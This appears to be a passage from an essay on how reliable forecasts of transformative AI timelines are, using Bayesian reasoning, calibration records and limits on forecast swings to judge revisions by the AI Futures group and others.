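The size of the revisions supports the view that nobody can predict the threshold. In December 2025 the AI Futures group's model forecast an automated coder in a little over five years. Eleven months later, the same group thought a more demanding milestone would probably arrive within 14 months. Forecasts have also erred in both directions. Moravec expected human-level AI by about 2010, which was too early, while Cotra's median of 2052 now looks too late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she had already brought it forward to 2040 by 2022.

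Forecasts should change when good evidence arrives. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, the predicted dates stayed a constant distance away, which suggests that the forecasters were learning nothing as the years passed. The AI Futures forecasters have moved their dates for reasons that others can inspect, but it matters whether those reasons were new evidence about the world. The December 2025 revision came largely from rebuilding the model, so it shows how much the date depended on the forecasters' choices. The November 2026 revision came largely from a measurement of AI research, which is the kind of evidence that should move a forecast if the threshold is getting close enough to observe.

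The surprise in November cannot settle the question. Events with a 4 per cent chance happen once in 25 times even when the forecaster has the odds right, and this group has published many forecasts. The surprise may also be smaller than it looks. If Anthropic is progressing 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and AI explains 80 per cent of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected.

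The surprise counts against the August model. Suppose an event like this had a 4 per cent chance if the model was sound and a 20 per cent chance if it was not (the second figure is invented). Someone who had thought the model equally likely to be sound or unsound should now put the chance that it is sound at one in six. But a bad model does not show that a better one is impossible. To show that, a sceptic would need evidence that forecasts keep failing after forecasters have learned from their mistakes.

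Judging how reliable these forecasts are would take a longer record of predictions that people can check before the threshold arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic's forecast for lacking such intermediate predictions. Forecasters could publish, every quarter, a range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the next estimate of the speed-up due to AI. One miss would be weak evidence against them, because it has a 20 per cent chance if the ranges are as good as claimed and a 50 per cent chance if they are right only half the time. Over ten independent quarters, the chance of five or more misses would be 3 per cent in the first case and 62 per cent in the second.

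But ten quarters is two and a half years, and the AI Futures forecasters expect the threshold sooner. To build a useful record in time, they would have to predict several quantities at several companies at once, including the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. These forecasts would often be wrong at the same time, so ten of them would provide less information than ten independent ones.

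A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked whether big swings in the forecast would be visible well in advance or could happen suddenly. Probability theory cannot be used to predict when the swings will come, but it does limit how large they should be in total. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist before 2029, and then updates correctly as evidence arrives. The squares of the later changes in that probability should add up, on average, to 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) by the time the answer is known. A rise from 50 to 80 per cent and then to 100 adds up to 0.13. Going from 50 to 80, back to 40 and up to 85 already adds up to 0.45. One total that high could be bad luck, but totals well above the expected average on many questions would show that forecasters were overreacting to new results.

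If forecasters are using all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to guess whether their next revision will make their forecast date earlier or later. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates would support Mowshowitz's charge that they respond too slowly. Governments could then improve on the published dates simply by assuming that the next revision will go the same way.

Even a clear failure to reach the threshold in 2027 might be hard to interpret. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments substantially slow development, as the forecasters recommend, that condition will not hold and nobody will find out whether the date was right.
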